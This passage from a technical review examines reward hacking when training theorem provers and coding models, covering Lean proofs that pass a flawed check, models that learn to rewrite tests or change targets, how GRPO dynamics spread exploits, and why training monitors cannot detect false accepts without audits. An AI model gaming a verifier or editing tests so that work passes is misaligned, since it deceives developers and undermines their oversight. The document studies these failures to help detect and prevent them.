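| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |

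"Real" means only that the proof didn't depend on `sorryAx`, since the audit did not cover mistakes in the formal statements.

Guided search clearly found more false proofs than plain sampling, nearly three times as many at 32 attempts and more than twice as many at 128. But it also found more real proofs, 1.8 times as many at 32 attempts and 2.5 times as many at 128. The share of accepted proofs that were false was higher with guided search at 32 attempts (41%, against 31% for plain sampling) and about the same for both methods at 128. The difference at 32 attempts is weak evidence that guided search raises this share, because plain sampling had only 13 accepted proofs. If two of its nine real proofs had been false, its share would have been 46%, higher than that of guided search.

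Giving plain sampling more attempts changed its share of false proofs more than adding guidance did. Quadrupling its budget added one real proof and four false ones. Guided search used its extra attempts better, adding nine real proofs and eight false ones.

A simple explanation is that, with plain sampling, the prover runs out of theorems it can really prove. Suppose a prover works on 100 theorems. For 10 of them, one in five attempts produces a valid proof. It can't prove the other 90, but one in 1,000 attempts on those produces a false proof that is accepted. With 32 attempts per theorem, it finds valid proofs for about 10 theorems and accepted false proofs for about 3, so 22% of the theorems counted as solved have false proofs. With 128 attempts, it still finds valid proofs for 10 but accepted false proofs for about 11, and the false share rises to 52%.

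The prover is the same in both cases, and about 4% of its accepted attempts are false proofs whatever the budget. The share rises only when each theorem counts once, as on a benchmark. In training, the effect would lie in between, because GRPO reinforces a lone success more strongly than one success among several. With 32 attempts per theorem, false proofs would receive about 11% of the reinforcement that GRPO gives to accepted proofs. A benchmark can therefore overstate how much of a training signal comes from an exploit, while a count of accepted attempts understates it.

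### Whether the score was to blame

Unlike plain sampling, guided search has the prover work from a plan and uses scores to choose which plan to develop. Either difference could have produced the extra false proofs.

Vamshi and Yang compared search with and without steering on MiniF2F, where none of DeepSeek's accepted proofs turned out to be false. With 32 attempts, plain sampling solved 75.2% of the problems. Proposing all 16 steps at once, without steering, solved 74.5%. Guided search with only the critic's ratings solved 73.7%, and adding the compile rate raised this to 77.1%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the compile rate, the part of the score that a false proof can raise.

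They published no such breakdown for PutnamBench. Scores could influence at most three of its four search rounds, since the first always starts from the bare theorem. A single false proof also had less influence at the larger budget. It added 0.5 to a step's score when the step had two proofs, but only 0.125 when it had eight. That might be why guidance raised the hacked share at 32 attempts and not at 128, but the counts are too small to tell. A better test would repeat the PutnamBench search with the axiom check inside the score. If steering was responsible, most of the extra false proofs should disappear, because they would no longer attract further attempts.

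Vamshi and Yang write that the search "could increase" the number of false proofs in a model that already produces them, but they do not attribute the false proofs to the search. This caution is reasonable because they ran PutnamBench only once, compared with five times for the other benchmarks, and their results cover one exploit that was already known. They also did no training, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding the false proofs would have made them more common.

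### Provers with nothing to multiply

The same search produced no false accepts of this kind in two other provers. With 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 18 PutnamBench problems by plain sampling and 26 by guided search. With 128 attempts, it solved 22 and 36. All of these proofs passed the audit. None of the accepted proofs from a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover depended on `sorryAx` either, though Vamshi and Yang list no PutnamBench score for it.

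DeepSeek's prover had no false accepts on the MiniF2F test set or on two physics benchmarks. Some of its attempts resembled the exploit, but none of these were accepted. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the prover had too little knowledge of formalised graduate physics to write the surrounding code that the exploit needs.

These results support multiplication. Guidance helped Goedel's prover find up to 14 more real proofs without finding the exploit, so a wider search does not always lead to it. The prover's existing tendencies in writing proofs seem to matter more.

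But a training run can produce false proofs that an audit of this size would miss. Goedel's prover made about 211,000 attempts on PutnamBench across both methods and both budgets. If it wrote a false proof that the checker accepted once in 400,000 attempts on average, there would be a 59% chance of seeing none. In 100 training rounds of the size DeepSeek used, about 819,000 attempts, there would be an 87% chance of at least one. Developers would probably say the model had discovered a new exploit, even though it could have written that proof from the start. For the purposes of training, an exploit is new only if the starting model would be unlikely to produce it in the whole run.

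### Mistakes that training did not spread

Experiments that reward false accepts in training come mostly from programming. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. In one set of runs, programs earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, they had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise instead. Zhang registered the main predictions in advance and ran each version five times.

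Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. In training against the original tests, this share was 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last. Two other small models showed no growth either, even when Zhang trained them for twice as long. (For one of these models, the longer experiment could easily have missed a slow rise.)

The false accepts earned reward. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones, so GRPO reinforced only false accepts. The model trained on the original tests ended up with 8.4 points more training reward than the one trained on the extra tests, but the two differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. Zhang checked all 2,821 false accepts from the first model and confirmed that 48% were really wrong. Many of the others had failed because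 of faults in the extra tests.

Zhang concludes that training selected for mistakes the models already made. On 9 of the 11 exercises that most persistently produced false accepts, the same characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'. The mistakes also had little in common, so learning to make one would be of little use on another exercise. On one exercise, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating.

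Each faulty Lean statement helps a prover only with its own theorem, so Zhang's results suggest that a training set can contain some of these statements without the problem growing. The results are less relevant to a trick like `apply?`, which works on many theorems.

### Habits that training multiplies

Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic, using checks with deliberate flaws that could be exploited on every problem. When the check accepted answers close enough to the correct one, almost every attempt was earning a reward by about step 50, or 12,800 attempts. Learning then stalled because the attempts no longer differed in reward.

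Gupta and Joshi's word triggers show how much the model's existing habits matter. Models rewarded for the word "python" wrote made-up Python, though they could have added the word to ordinary solutions. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss in accuracy followed the product of how often the model used the trigger at the start of training and how much better than average those attempts scored. If the model never writes an exploit at the start, that product is zero, however high the exploit would score.

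Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, changed the starting frequency directly. Their models had to fill in a Python file to combine a set of numbers and reach a target, as in the television game Countdown. A second file contained the test. A model could edit both files, so it could cheat by making the test always pass or by changing the target to a number it could reach.

With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. Before training the other six with reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of two of them peaked between 80% and 90%, and both exceeded 96% in the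 final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero despite the same fine-tuning.

To test whether those examples were the cause, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with one of the two worst models. Its cheating stayed near zero, even though the test still had its flaw and training still rewarded exploiting it. The model also solved more problems honestly than under any other remedy they tried.

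The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned model that Khalifa and colleagues examined most closely nearly always rewrote the test, while one that learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. Nobody had shown the second model that trick, so it is more likely to have discovered it, though it may have had some tendency to do this before that training.

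Expert iteration exposes theorem provers to the same risk, because any false proofs the checker accepts become examples for the next round of fine-tuning. At least 9% of the PutnamBench solutions that DeepSeek's small model produced without reasoning were false, well above the 1.2% that was enough for Khalifa and colleagues' models. One of the 439 published MiniF2F solutions (0.2%) was false, a lower proportion than any Khalifa and colleagues tested. A strict check on the stored proofs before each round of fine-tuning would remove such examples and take much less computation than checking every attempt during reinforcement learning.

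### Shortcuts that appeared during training

Moya and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* as a case of reinforcement learning amplifying behaviour that models had acquired earlier. They cite an experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) as a case of it producing new behaviour.

The task was to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The check tested only whether an answer gave the right direction for the trains in the example, so a model could skip the rule and list the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, Helff and colleagues wrote a second check that renames all the trains and cars and tests the answer again. The renaming makes a list of names fail without affecting a real rule.

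They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that differed only in which check decided the reward. When the second check decided it, the two checks gave similar rewards throughout training. When the first, flawed check decided it, the rewards were similar until about step 250. After that, the reward from the flawed check kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale.

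This is the best evidence that training can discover an exploit, but the starting model may already have used it occasionally. A gap near zero on a graph of average rewards is compatible with a model that lists the trains once in 1,000 attempts, and Helff and colleagues do not report how often the starting model did so. Among the other models they tested, eight that had probably not learned by this kind of reinforcement learning gave no such answers across 8,000 tasks. A 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 gave none in 1,000, while its successor, Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, gave 13. The behaviour must at least have been rare before training rewarded it.

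They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort. This is close to a test of wider search alone, since the model and the flawed check stay the same while the model spends longer looking for an answer. The numbers of answers below, for 1,000 tasks, follow from their published accuracies:

| Reasoning effort | Real rules | Shortcuts | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 550 | 0 | 0% |
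| Medium | about 680 | 32 | 4.5% |
| High | about 795 | 83 | 9.5% |

More effort produced many more real rules, but it also raised the hacked share. At high effort, 59 of the 83 shortcuts were on the hardest quarter of the tasks, where the model found a real rule 44% of the time. The full-sized GPT-5 found real rules for more tasks and gave only 4 shortcuts. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, gave 368 shortcuts and about 470 real rules, a hacked share of 44%. A longer search therefore increased the proportion of false answers, but a model's ability to find real ones made a larger difference. The comparison can't show what more exploration would do during training, because GPT-5 mini was already trained and earned no reward for these answers.

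### Ability and inclination

A model that can find an exploit may still not use it. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI tried to produce cheating through reinforcement learning. The researchers assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, and included enough hints in the problem descriptions to work out each exploit. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheats were genuine but faulty solutions that had passed weak tests, like the false accepts in Zhang's experiment.

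EleutherAI next fine-tuned larger models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. This gap came mainly from how readily each model cheated unprompted, rather than from its ability to find new exploits.

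This is consistent with the kernel bugs of 2026, most of which were found in deliberate bug hunts. A prover that is trying to prove theorems may be just as able to find such a bug but never try. Wider sampling would make its proofs more varied, but mostly in their mathematics rather than in attacks on Lean.

Whether a flawed reward harms a model still depends on the model's ability. Arunkumar and colleagues, whose flawed reward taught models to pad their explanations more, repeated the experiment with a small model, Phi-3.5-mini. When it started with a true score of 0.67, training on the flawed reward did it no clear harm. After more fine-tuning had raised its starting score to 0.76, the same training left it 0.09 below a model trained on the true score. In the original runs, the model already cited between five and six features at the start of training, and this rose to between seven and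 nine by the end. The reward strengthened this existing habit only in models that were already good enough at the task.

### The missing experiment

No published study of theorem provers appears to vary the amount of exploration, or an auxiliary reward, while leaving a known flaw in the final check unchanged. The closest test of an auxiliary reward is the earlier experiment that gave coding models partial credit, which did not significantly change when cheating began to rise sharply.

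The closest study on exploration is *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which examines how the variety of a model's outputs affects training on random rewards. Its results don't carry over to false proofs, because random rewards contain no exploit for a wider search to find. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has studied how the number of attempts in a group interacts with errors that affect several of those attempts at once.

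The two provers in the PutnamBench audit would suit the missing experiment because DeepSeek's already writes the `apply?` exploit and Goedel's apparently doesn't. Researchers could train each prover twice in Lean 4.15.0, once with narrow sampling and once with wide sampling, using a harness that only scans for `sorry`. They would use the axiom list to count false accepts but keep it out of the reward. If wider sampling made false accepts more common only in DeepSeek's prover, that would suggest that broader search multiplies an exploit the prover already uses. If Goedel's prover also began to produce them, and large samples from its starting version contained none, exploration would have discovered the exploit.

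## How large a verifier gap training can tolerate

A false accept can earn reward without becoming more common. In Zhang's coding runs, the share of false accepts stayed near 15%. But cheats making up just 1.2% of the fine-tuning data were enough to make two of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheat nearly all the time. The verifier gap that training can tolerate therefore can't be expressed as a simple percentage.

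### When the hacked share grows

The growth condition of Moya and colleagues, given earlier, comes from following the ratio of false accepts, or "hacks", to correct attempts. If p_G and p_H are the chances of a correct attempt and a hack, the total acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H and the hacked share is q = p_H/p. Under a 0-or-1 reward, the logarithm of p_H/p_G, which rises exactly when q does, changes at the rate

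p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

As before, s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions that favour correct, hacked and rejected attempts.

Moya and colleagues call the last term *hack bias*. Hacks earn the same reward as correct attempts, so training reinforces each in proportion to its share of the accepted attempts.

The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. Training moves the model away from rejected attempts and towards correct ones, and leakage measures whether that same move favours hacks even more than correct attempts. It is positive if, say, real proofs use more automation than failed ones and exploits use more still. It is negative if exploits look more like failures than real proofs do. The hacked share then grows only if hack bias outweighs the leakage, which happens when

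q > −leakage / ‖s_H − s_G‖²

This threshold can be below 0, in which case any hacked share grows, or above 1, in which case no hacked share grows. It also changes during training because the directions depend on the current model.

Correct answers can increase even as the hacked share grows, because the total acceptance rate is rising too. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correct answers kept increasing when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

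They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the check would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

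### Three options with separate parameters

The growth condition is easiest to see in a model with only three options. Facing one theorem, a prover can write a real proof, use an exploit or fail. Each option has its own parameter, and the softmax function turns the three parameters into probabilities. An ordinary policy gradient changes an option's parameter at the rate p_i(r_i − J), where r_i is the option's reward and J is the mean reward over all attempts. The log ratio of hacks to proofs therefore changes at the rate

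p_H(r_H − J) − p_G(r_G − J)

With the final reward alone, both kinds of accepted attempt earn 1, so this simplifies to (1 − p)(p_H − p_G). The hacked share grows only if hacks are already more common than real proofs, so the threshold is one half. The general condition gives the same threshold, since the leakage here is −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2.

Suppose the prover writes a real proof in 1% of attempts and uses the exploit in 0.7%, a hacked share of 41%:

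| Rewards | Real proof earns | Exploit earns | Mean reward J | Rate of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 1 | 1 | 0.017 | −0.0029 |
| Equal bonuses of 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0255 | −0.0044 |
| Bonuses of 0.2 and 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.026 | +0.0021 |

Equal bonuses make the hacked share fall slightly faster, but unequal bonuses can make it grow. If real proofs earn an extra 0.2, for example, the hacked share starts to grow once the exploit's bonus exceeds about 0.7. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, which multiplies every rate for this theorem by the same positive number. This doesn't affect whether the hacked share grows or shrinks, only how fast.

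Gating doesn't prevent this, because the final check accepts the exploit, which then receives the bonus. A gated bonus for short proofs with no failed tactics could easily favour an exploit that closes a hard goal in one line. In the last row of the table, real proofs also become more common, by about 3.7% per unit of training time compared with 3.9% for the exploit. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see it rising faster than without the bonuses.

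The threshold is one half because each option's update is multiplied by its own probability. Training learns about an option only when the prover tries it, so common options gain faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a similar model with several correct options, the one that starts with the highest probability eventually takes over. When He and colleagues trained a Lean prover, they saw a similar effect, as GRPO mostly strengthened proofs the model was already likely to write.

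This protects against rare exploits, but a bonus for unlikely proofs weakens this protection. At the widest difference He and colleagues' bonus allows, the real proof in the example would earn 0.75 and the exploit 1. The rate would then be −0.0005, so the hacked share would still fall, but only about a sixth as fast as without the bonus.

A *natural* policy gradient does not favour an option for being common. It measures the size of a training step by the change in the model's output probabilities instead of the change in its parameters. In the three-option model, this cancels the factor p_i, so the log ratio changes at the rate r_H − r_G. With equal rewards, the hacked share stays at 41%. With the unequal bonuses in the last row, the rate is +0.8, however rare the exploit is. If the exploit appeared in one attempt in 100,000, the ordinary gradient would still favour the real proof, at a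 rate of about −0.012, while the natural gradient would favour the exploit.

Rad and colleagues obtain the natural version by penalising updates that move far from the current model. Training a real prover probably doesn't exactly match either version, which is one reason not to treat 50% as a safety margin.

### When theorems share an exploit

Another reason is that a prover uses the same parameters for every theorem, so what it learns on one, such as writing `apply?`, carries over to others.

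Suppose there are 100 theorems, each with its own proof and its own parameter, but a single exploit works on all of them and depends on one shared parameter. Training on any theorem can then reinforce the exploit, while each proof is reinforced only by training on its own theorem. If the probabilities are the same on every theorem, the hacked share grows as soon as p_H exceeds a hundredth of p_G, so the threshold drops from 50% to about 1%.

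The threshold rises to about 99% in the reverse arrangement, where one shared proving skill works on all 100 theorems and each theorem has its own flaw, such as a mistake in its formal statement. Both cases are extreme, since real proofs share some ideas and exploits need some adapting, but they fit the two results from programming. The accepted mistakes in Zhang's study had little in common, while the models in Khalifa and colleagues' study could rewrite the test on every problem.

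The threshold also depends on the rejected attempts. In the earlier example with a single adjustable tactic, the threshold was 12.5% when 30% of rejected attempts used the tactic, and there was no threshold when only 10% did.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model, suggests that more varied training favors behavior that works on every task. The post is about models that reason about how to get reward, rather than simply doing each task well. In the toy model, such reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the tasks are varied enough. An exploit that works on any theorem has the same advantage, so adding new kinds of theorem to a training set could make such an exploit more competitive.

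Shared parameters can also make an exploit more common before the prover gets a reward for it. In a simulation of GRPO, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave each possible action a quality, which determined its reward, and a trait, which didn't. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany high quality and less common if they tended to accompany low quality. If valid proofs often use a tactic that an exploit also needs, the prover could learn most of the exploit from writing valid proofs.

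### Theorems without a real proof

A check's false-accept rate, the share of invalid attempts it accepts, is an average that hides the theorems where false accepts matter most. If a theorem is false or too hard for the prover, p_G is zero and every accepted attempt is a hack, however rare false accepts are, so no threshold applies. All other attempts on that theorem earn nothing, so training reinforces any exploit the prover can find.

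A small training set shows how much this can matter. Suppose that:

- The prover tries the same exploit in 1% of its attempts on every theorem, and a single shared parameter controls how often.
- The exploit passes the check 10% of the time. (Like `apply?`, it needs other conditions to be right.)
- Serious attempts succeed 20% of the time on provable theorems and never on the others.
- GRPO uses groups of 32 attempts.

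On a provable theorem, an attempt at the exploit does worse than a typical attempt, and its average advantage is −0.24. On a theorem with no reachable proof, it is the only kind of attempt that ever passes. A lone success in a group of 32 gets +5.6, and the average over all attempts at the exploit is +0.55. The overall effect depends on the mix of theorems:

| | 80 provable theorems, 20 others | 60 provable theorems, 40 others |
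|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| Hacked share of all accepted attempts | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Average advantage of an attempt at the exploit | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| Direction of training | exploit becomes rarer | exploit becomes more common |

The exploit spreads in the training set with the slightly lower false-accept rate. It starts to spread when about 31 in 100 theorems are unprovable. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of rewards, the threshold would be 50 in 100, because the exploit would have to pass more often than serious attempts succeed on average. The division gives extra weight to rare successes, and on unprovable theorems every success is a false accept.

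Improving the prover's honest ability can stop the exploit from spreading. If serious attempts succeeded 40% of the time on the 60 provable theorems, the exploit's average advantage would fall to about −0.15. A rise from 20% to 21%, about the size of the gain from Kim and Yun's tactic scores, would not be enough. But if the exploit passed every time, it would beat serious attempts on any theorem that the prover sometimes failed to prove.

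Training sets probably contain many statements of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean, far more than people could check by hand (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). In *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), Lean accepted only 28.1% of the 852,641 instances in the initial collection. A rejection doesn't show whether the statement was false or only the attempted proof was bad. When the developers generated easier variants of failed problems, Lean accepted 79.2% of the variants it checked.

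*AI4SLT* (2026), an account of formalising statistical learning theory in Lean with AI agents, describes three false target statements that passed several rounds of checking by AI. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which fails if the curve can rise above the rectangle. The agent kept reporting `sorry` and proposing increasingly drastic restructuring of the proof until a person constructed counterexamples. That agent reported that it had no proof, but in reinforcement learning such a report earns a reward of 0, while an exploit that passes earns 1. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

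Developers can remove many of these theorems by filtering for difficulty. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) kept theorems on which Lean had accepted between 2 and 16 of 32 attempts. A false theorem that an exploit passes once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 0.05% chance of getting through this filter. If the exploit passes in 5% of attempts, the chance is 48%, and the false theorem then looks like a suitably difficult problem. The filter therefore works well only if developers apply it while the exploit is still rare.

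They could also accept a proof that the statement is false. The prover could then earn the reward legitimately on false statements, but still not on statements that are too hard for it.

### Random errors and repeatable flaws

Some research on faulty checks suggests that training can tolerate very high error rates, but most of it assumes that the errors are random. Rad and colleagues' check, for instance, errs at random each time it evaluates an attempt. The direction of learning then depends on the chance that the check accepts a correct attempt minus the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. If the difference is positive, correct attempts eventually dominate. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, incorrect attempts dominate. Halving a positive difference roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

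Suppose the check randomly accepts 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. Valid proofs then earn 0.9 on average and every kind of invalid proof earns 0.1, so the prover gains nothing by favouring one kind of invalid proof over another. If the check instead has a repeatable flaw, one kind of invalid proof earns 1 every time.

Gupta and Joshi collect experiments on how much random reward error training can tolerate. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points, more than flipping the rewards of whole groups of attempts at rates of up to 15%.

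It is less clear whether more training makes up for random errors. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that random errors lower the final accuracy when training includes a common penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found, in tests on school mathematics with two small models, that the loss of accuracy persisted even with many more attempts per question. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by pointing out that Rad and colleagues' prediction of full recovery assumes no such penalty.

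Training can also correct for random verifier errors if their rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derives one correction that makes the reward right on average. It subtracts the false-accept rate from each reward, then divides by 1 minus the sum of the false-accept and false-reject rates. With both rates at 10%, an accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. The average reward is then 1 for valid proofs and 0 for invalid ones. The correction requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1, which is also the limit in El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis.

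The correction doesn't help against an exploit, because an invalid proof that passes every time earns an average reward of 1.125, more than a valid proof, which the check sometimes rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested the corrections by Cai and colleagues or by El Mansouri and colleagues against a false accept that a model can learn to produce.

Lean's false accepts are mostly repeatable, because the same version of Lean normally gives the same file the same verdict. Timeouts are an exception, but they reject proofs. The tolerance for 10% or 40% random error is therefore weak evidence of how large a verifier gap a prover can safely train against. Repeatability alone doesn't make a flaw dangerous, though, as Zhang's runs showed.

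Egashira and colleagues repeated their word-trigger experiment with many three-token sequences to see which repeatable flaws do harm. Common sequences led to collapse when they went with bad answers, and usually to a plateau when they went with good ones. Rare sequences that went with bad answers usually became rarer, because genuine successes pulled the model away from them.

That last form of protection disappears on a theorem the prover cannot prove. A correct checker would score every attempt 0, so there are no genuine successes to steer training away from the exploit.

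Egashira and colleagues also show that a smaller gap can do more harm. One of their checks accepted nearly correct answers on either side of the right one. When they halved this range, accepting only those above or only those below, the check made fewer errors at the start, but training gave worse results. The models seem to have learned from the one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate.

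Arunkumar and colleagues propose *selection error* as a better measure. It is the chance that a check scores the worse of two answers higher, with ties counting as half. Per unit of selection error, checks that scored answers too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as checks that scored too harshly. The damage varied between repeats of the experiment, so this figure is only a rough guide. A prover's developers could measure selection error on pairs of valid and invalid proofs, but they would have no such pairs for theorems the prover can't prove.

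Wrongly rejecting valid proofs slows training, but it is usually much safer than accepting invalid ones, which can teach the prover an exploit. When Egashira and colleagues' check rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving. Similarly, a prover whose harness rejects `native_decide` can often learn other ways to write a proof.

An occasional strict check may also be enough for milder flaws. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, using the true standard once every 10 training steps mostly prevented a plateau, but preventing a collapse took a strict check every second step. Even with these checks, the models in most cases kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Such a combination works less well in Lean, since an attempt that ends in a hidden `sorry` proves nothing, however good the rest is.

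### What the models leave out

In Rad and colleagues' equations, an option that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Language models give almost any text some probability, so zero in practice means too rare to come up. But a prover that learns metaprogramming to write better tactics also becomes more likely to produce exploits that need metaprogramming, and the three-option model cannot represent this change.

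The equations also assume a fixed check and a fixed set of theorems, but developers change both. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes training in which the problems became harder over time and the developers left out any theorem the model proved more than a quarter of the time. This makes training efficient, but it removes theorems on which honest proofs compete well with an exploit. Removing them could move a training set from the left column of the earlier table to the right one, even if the check stays the same.

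With finite samples, the outcome also depends on luck. If 1% of attempts are real proofs and 0.7% are the exploit, 58% of groups of 32 contain no accepted attempt. Another 32% contain exactly one, and in 41% of those it is the exploit, which then gets the whole +5.6. The equations predict that real proofs will win on average, but a few early false accepts could raise the hacked share above one half, after which training favours the exploit on average. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population. The fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes groups of 128.

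*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, examines a training method that gives more weight to rare successes. MaxRL weights each success by the number of failures in its group divided by the number of successes. A single success among 32 attempts therefore gets a weight of 31, while GRPO gives it about 5.6, the square root of 31. The larger weight helps a prover learn quickly from its first proof of a hard theorem, but it also makes the prover learn just as quickly from its first false accept.

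## Whether training would reveal a flawed check

A prover can learn an exploit from very few false accepts, so it matters how soon its developers notice the exploit. A training run logs every theorem, attempt and reward, and in at least one case this log led developers to an exploit. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 560-billion-parameter model whose share of accepted attempts rose sharply at around step 80. The developers investigated and found that their harness checked the target theorem but let the prover edit the context around it, for instance by adding its own definitions.

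But an exploit that spreads slowly might not cause such a jump, and a jump can also occur because the prover has learned a useful technique. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the log can resolve this ambiguity without some outside knowledge of which proofs are correct.

### What the log leaves open

Their argument concerns monitors, which are programs designed to detect hacking. A monitor may have access to every prompt, attempt and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. It lacks only evidence of correctness other than the check's verdicts.

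A training run would produce the same log whether every accepted proof is real or some are false accepts. The prover starts from the same parameters either way, so with the same random choices it writes the same first attempt. The check is the same program, so it returns the same verdict, and training makes the same update. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt.

Therefore, no monitor can detect false accepts from the log alone. A monitor that raises the alarm 90% of the time when there are false accepts would also raise it 90% of the time when there are none.

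Knowing that some accepted proofs are false doesn't reveal which ones. For any division of the accepted proofs into real and false, the log is equally consistent with the same division with the labels swapped, so any conclusion a monitor draws about a particular proof is wrong in one of the two cases.

The same swap rules out a guaranteed fix. Ideally, developers would adjust training to make false accepts rarer without making real proofs rarer, which Moya and colleagues call selective control. But an adjustment that does this under one set of labels makes real proofs rarer under the swapped set. Common safeguards don't guarantee selective control either. For example, a penalty for moving far from the starting model limits how much the rate of false accepts can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

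These are limits on what can be guaranteed, and knowledge of the task can overcome them. *GAR* (2025), which describes an adversarial method for training provers, tracked how often a prover altered the statement it was supposed to prove. Without a penalty for this, the prover had altered 74% of statements at least once by the fourth training step, while with the penalty the rate stayed below 40%. Anyone could get this count from a log, but only someone who knows that a proof must prove the statement as given would recognize it as a sign of hacking. Similarly, the jump that Wang and colleagues saw was probably suspicious because provers don't usually improve so fast.

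### Correcting training with audits

An audit, in the sense Moya and colleagues use, reveals whether an accepted attempt is really correct. They use audits to steer training as well as to raise an alarm. Each round of their method, projected audit correction, goes as follows:

1. The model writes its attempts, and the check accepts or rejects them as usual.
2. An auditor examines a random sample of the accepted attempts.
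3. The false accepts in the sample give an estimate of the direction in parameter space that makes false accepts more common. If the auditor examines a quarter of the accepted attempts, each false accept counts four times, to stand in for those outside the sample.
4. The method removes the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate. This is the projection.
5. Training takes its ordinary GRPO step, then a step away from the direction that remains.

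The earlier model with three options shows what the projection does. Suppose the prover writes a real proof 30% of the time, uses the exploit 30% of the time and fails 40% of the time. A small step directly away from the exploit changes the three parameters in these proportions:

| | Real proof | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| With projection | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

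Without the projection, the correction reinforces failed attempts more than real proofs. The projection keeps the acceptance rate the same for a small enough step, so all the probability taken from the exploit goes to real proofs.

Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task described earlier, where the check covers only the last two digits and GRPO taught the model to exploit that. These are averages over five runs, on test prompts:

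| Training | Accepted attempts audited | Correct | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With correction but no projection | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With correction but no projection | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

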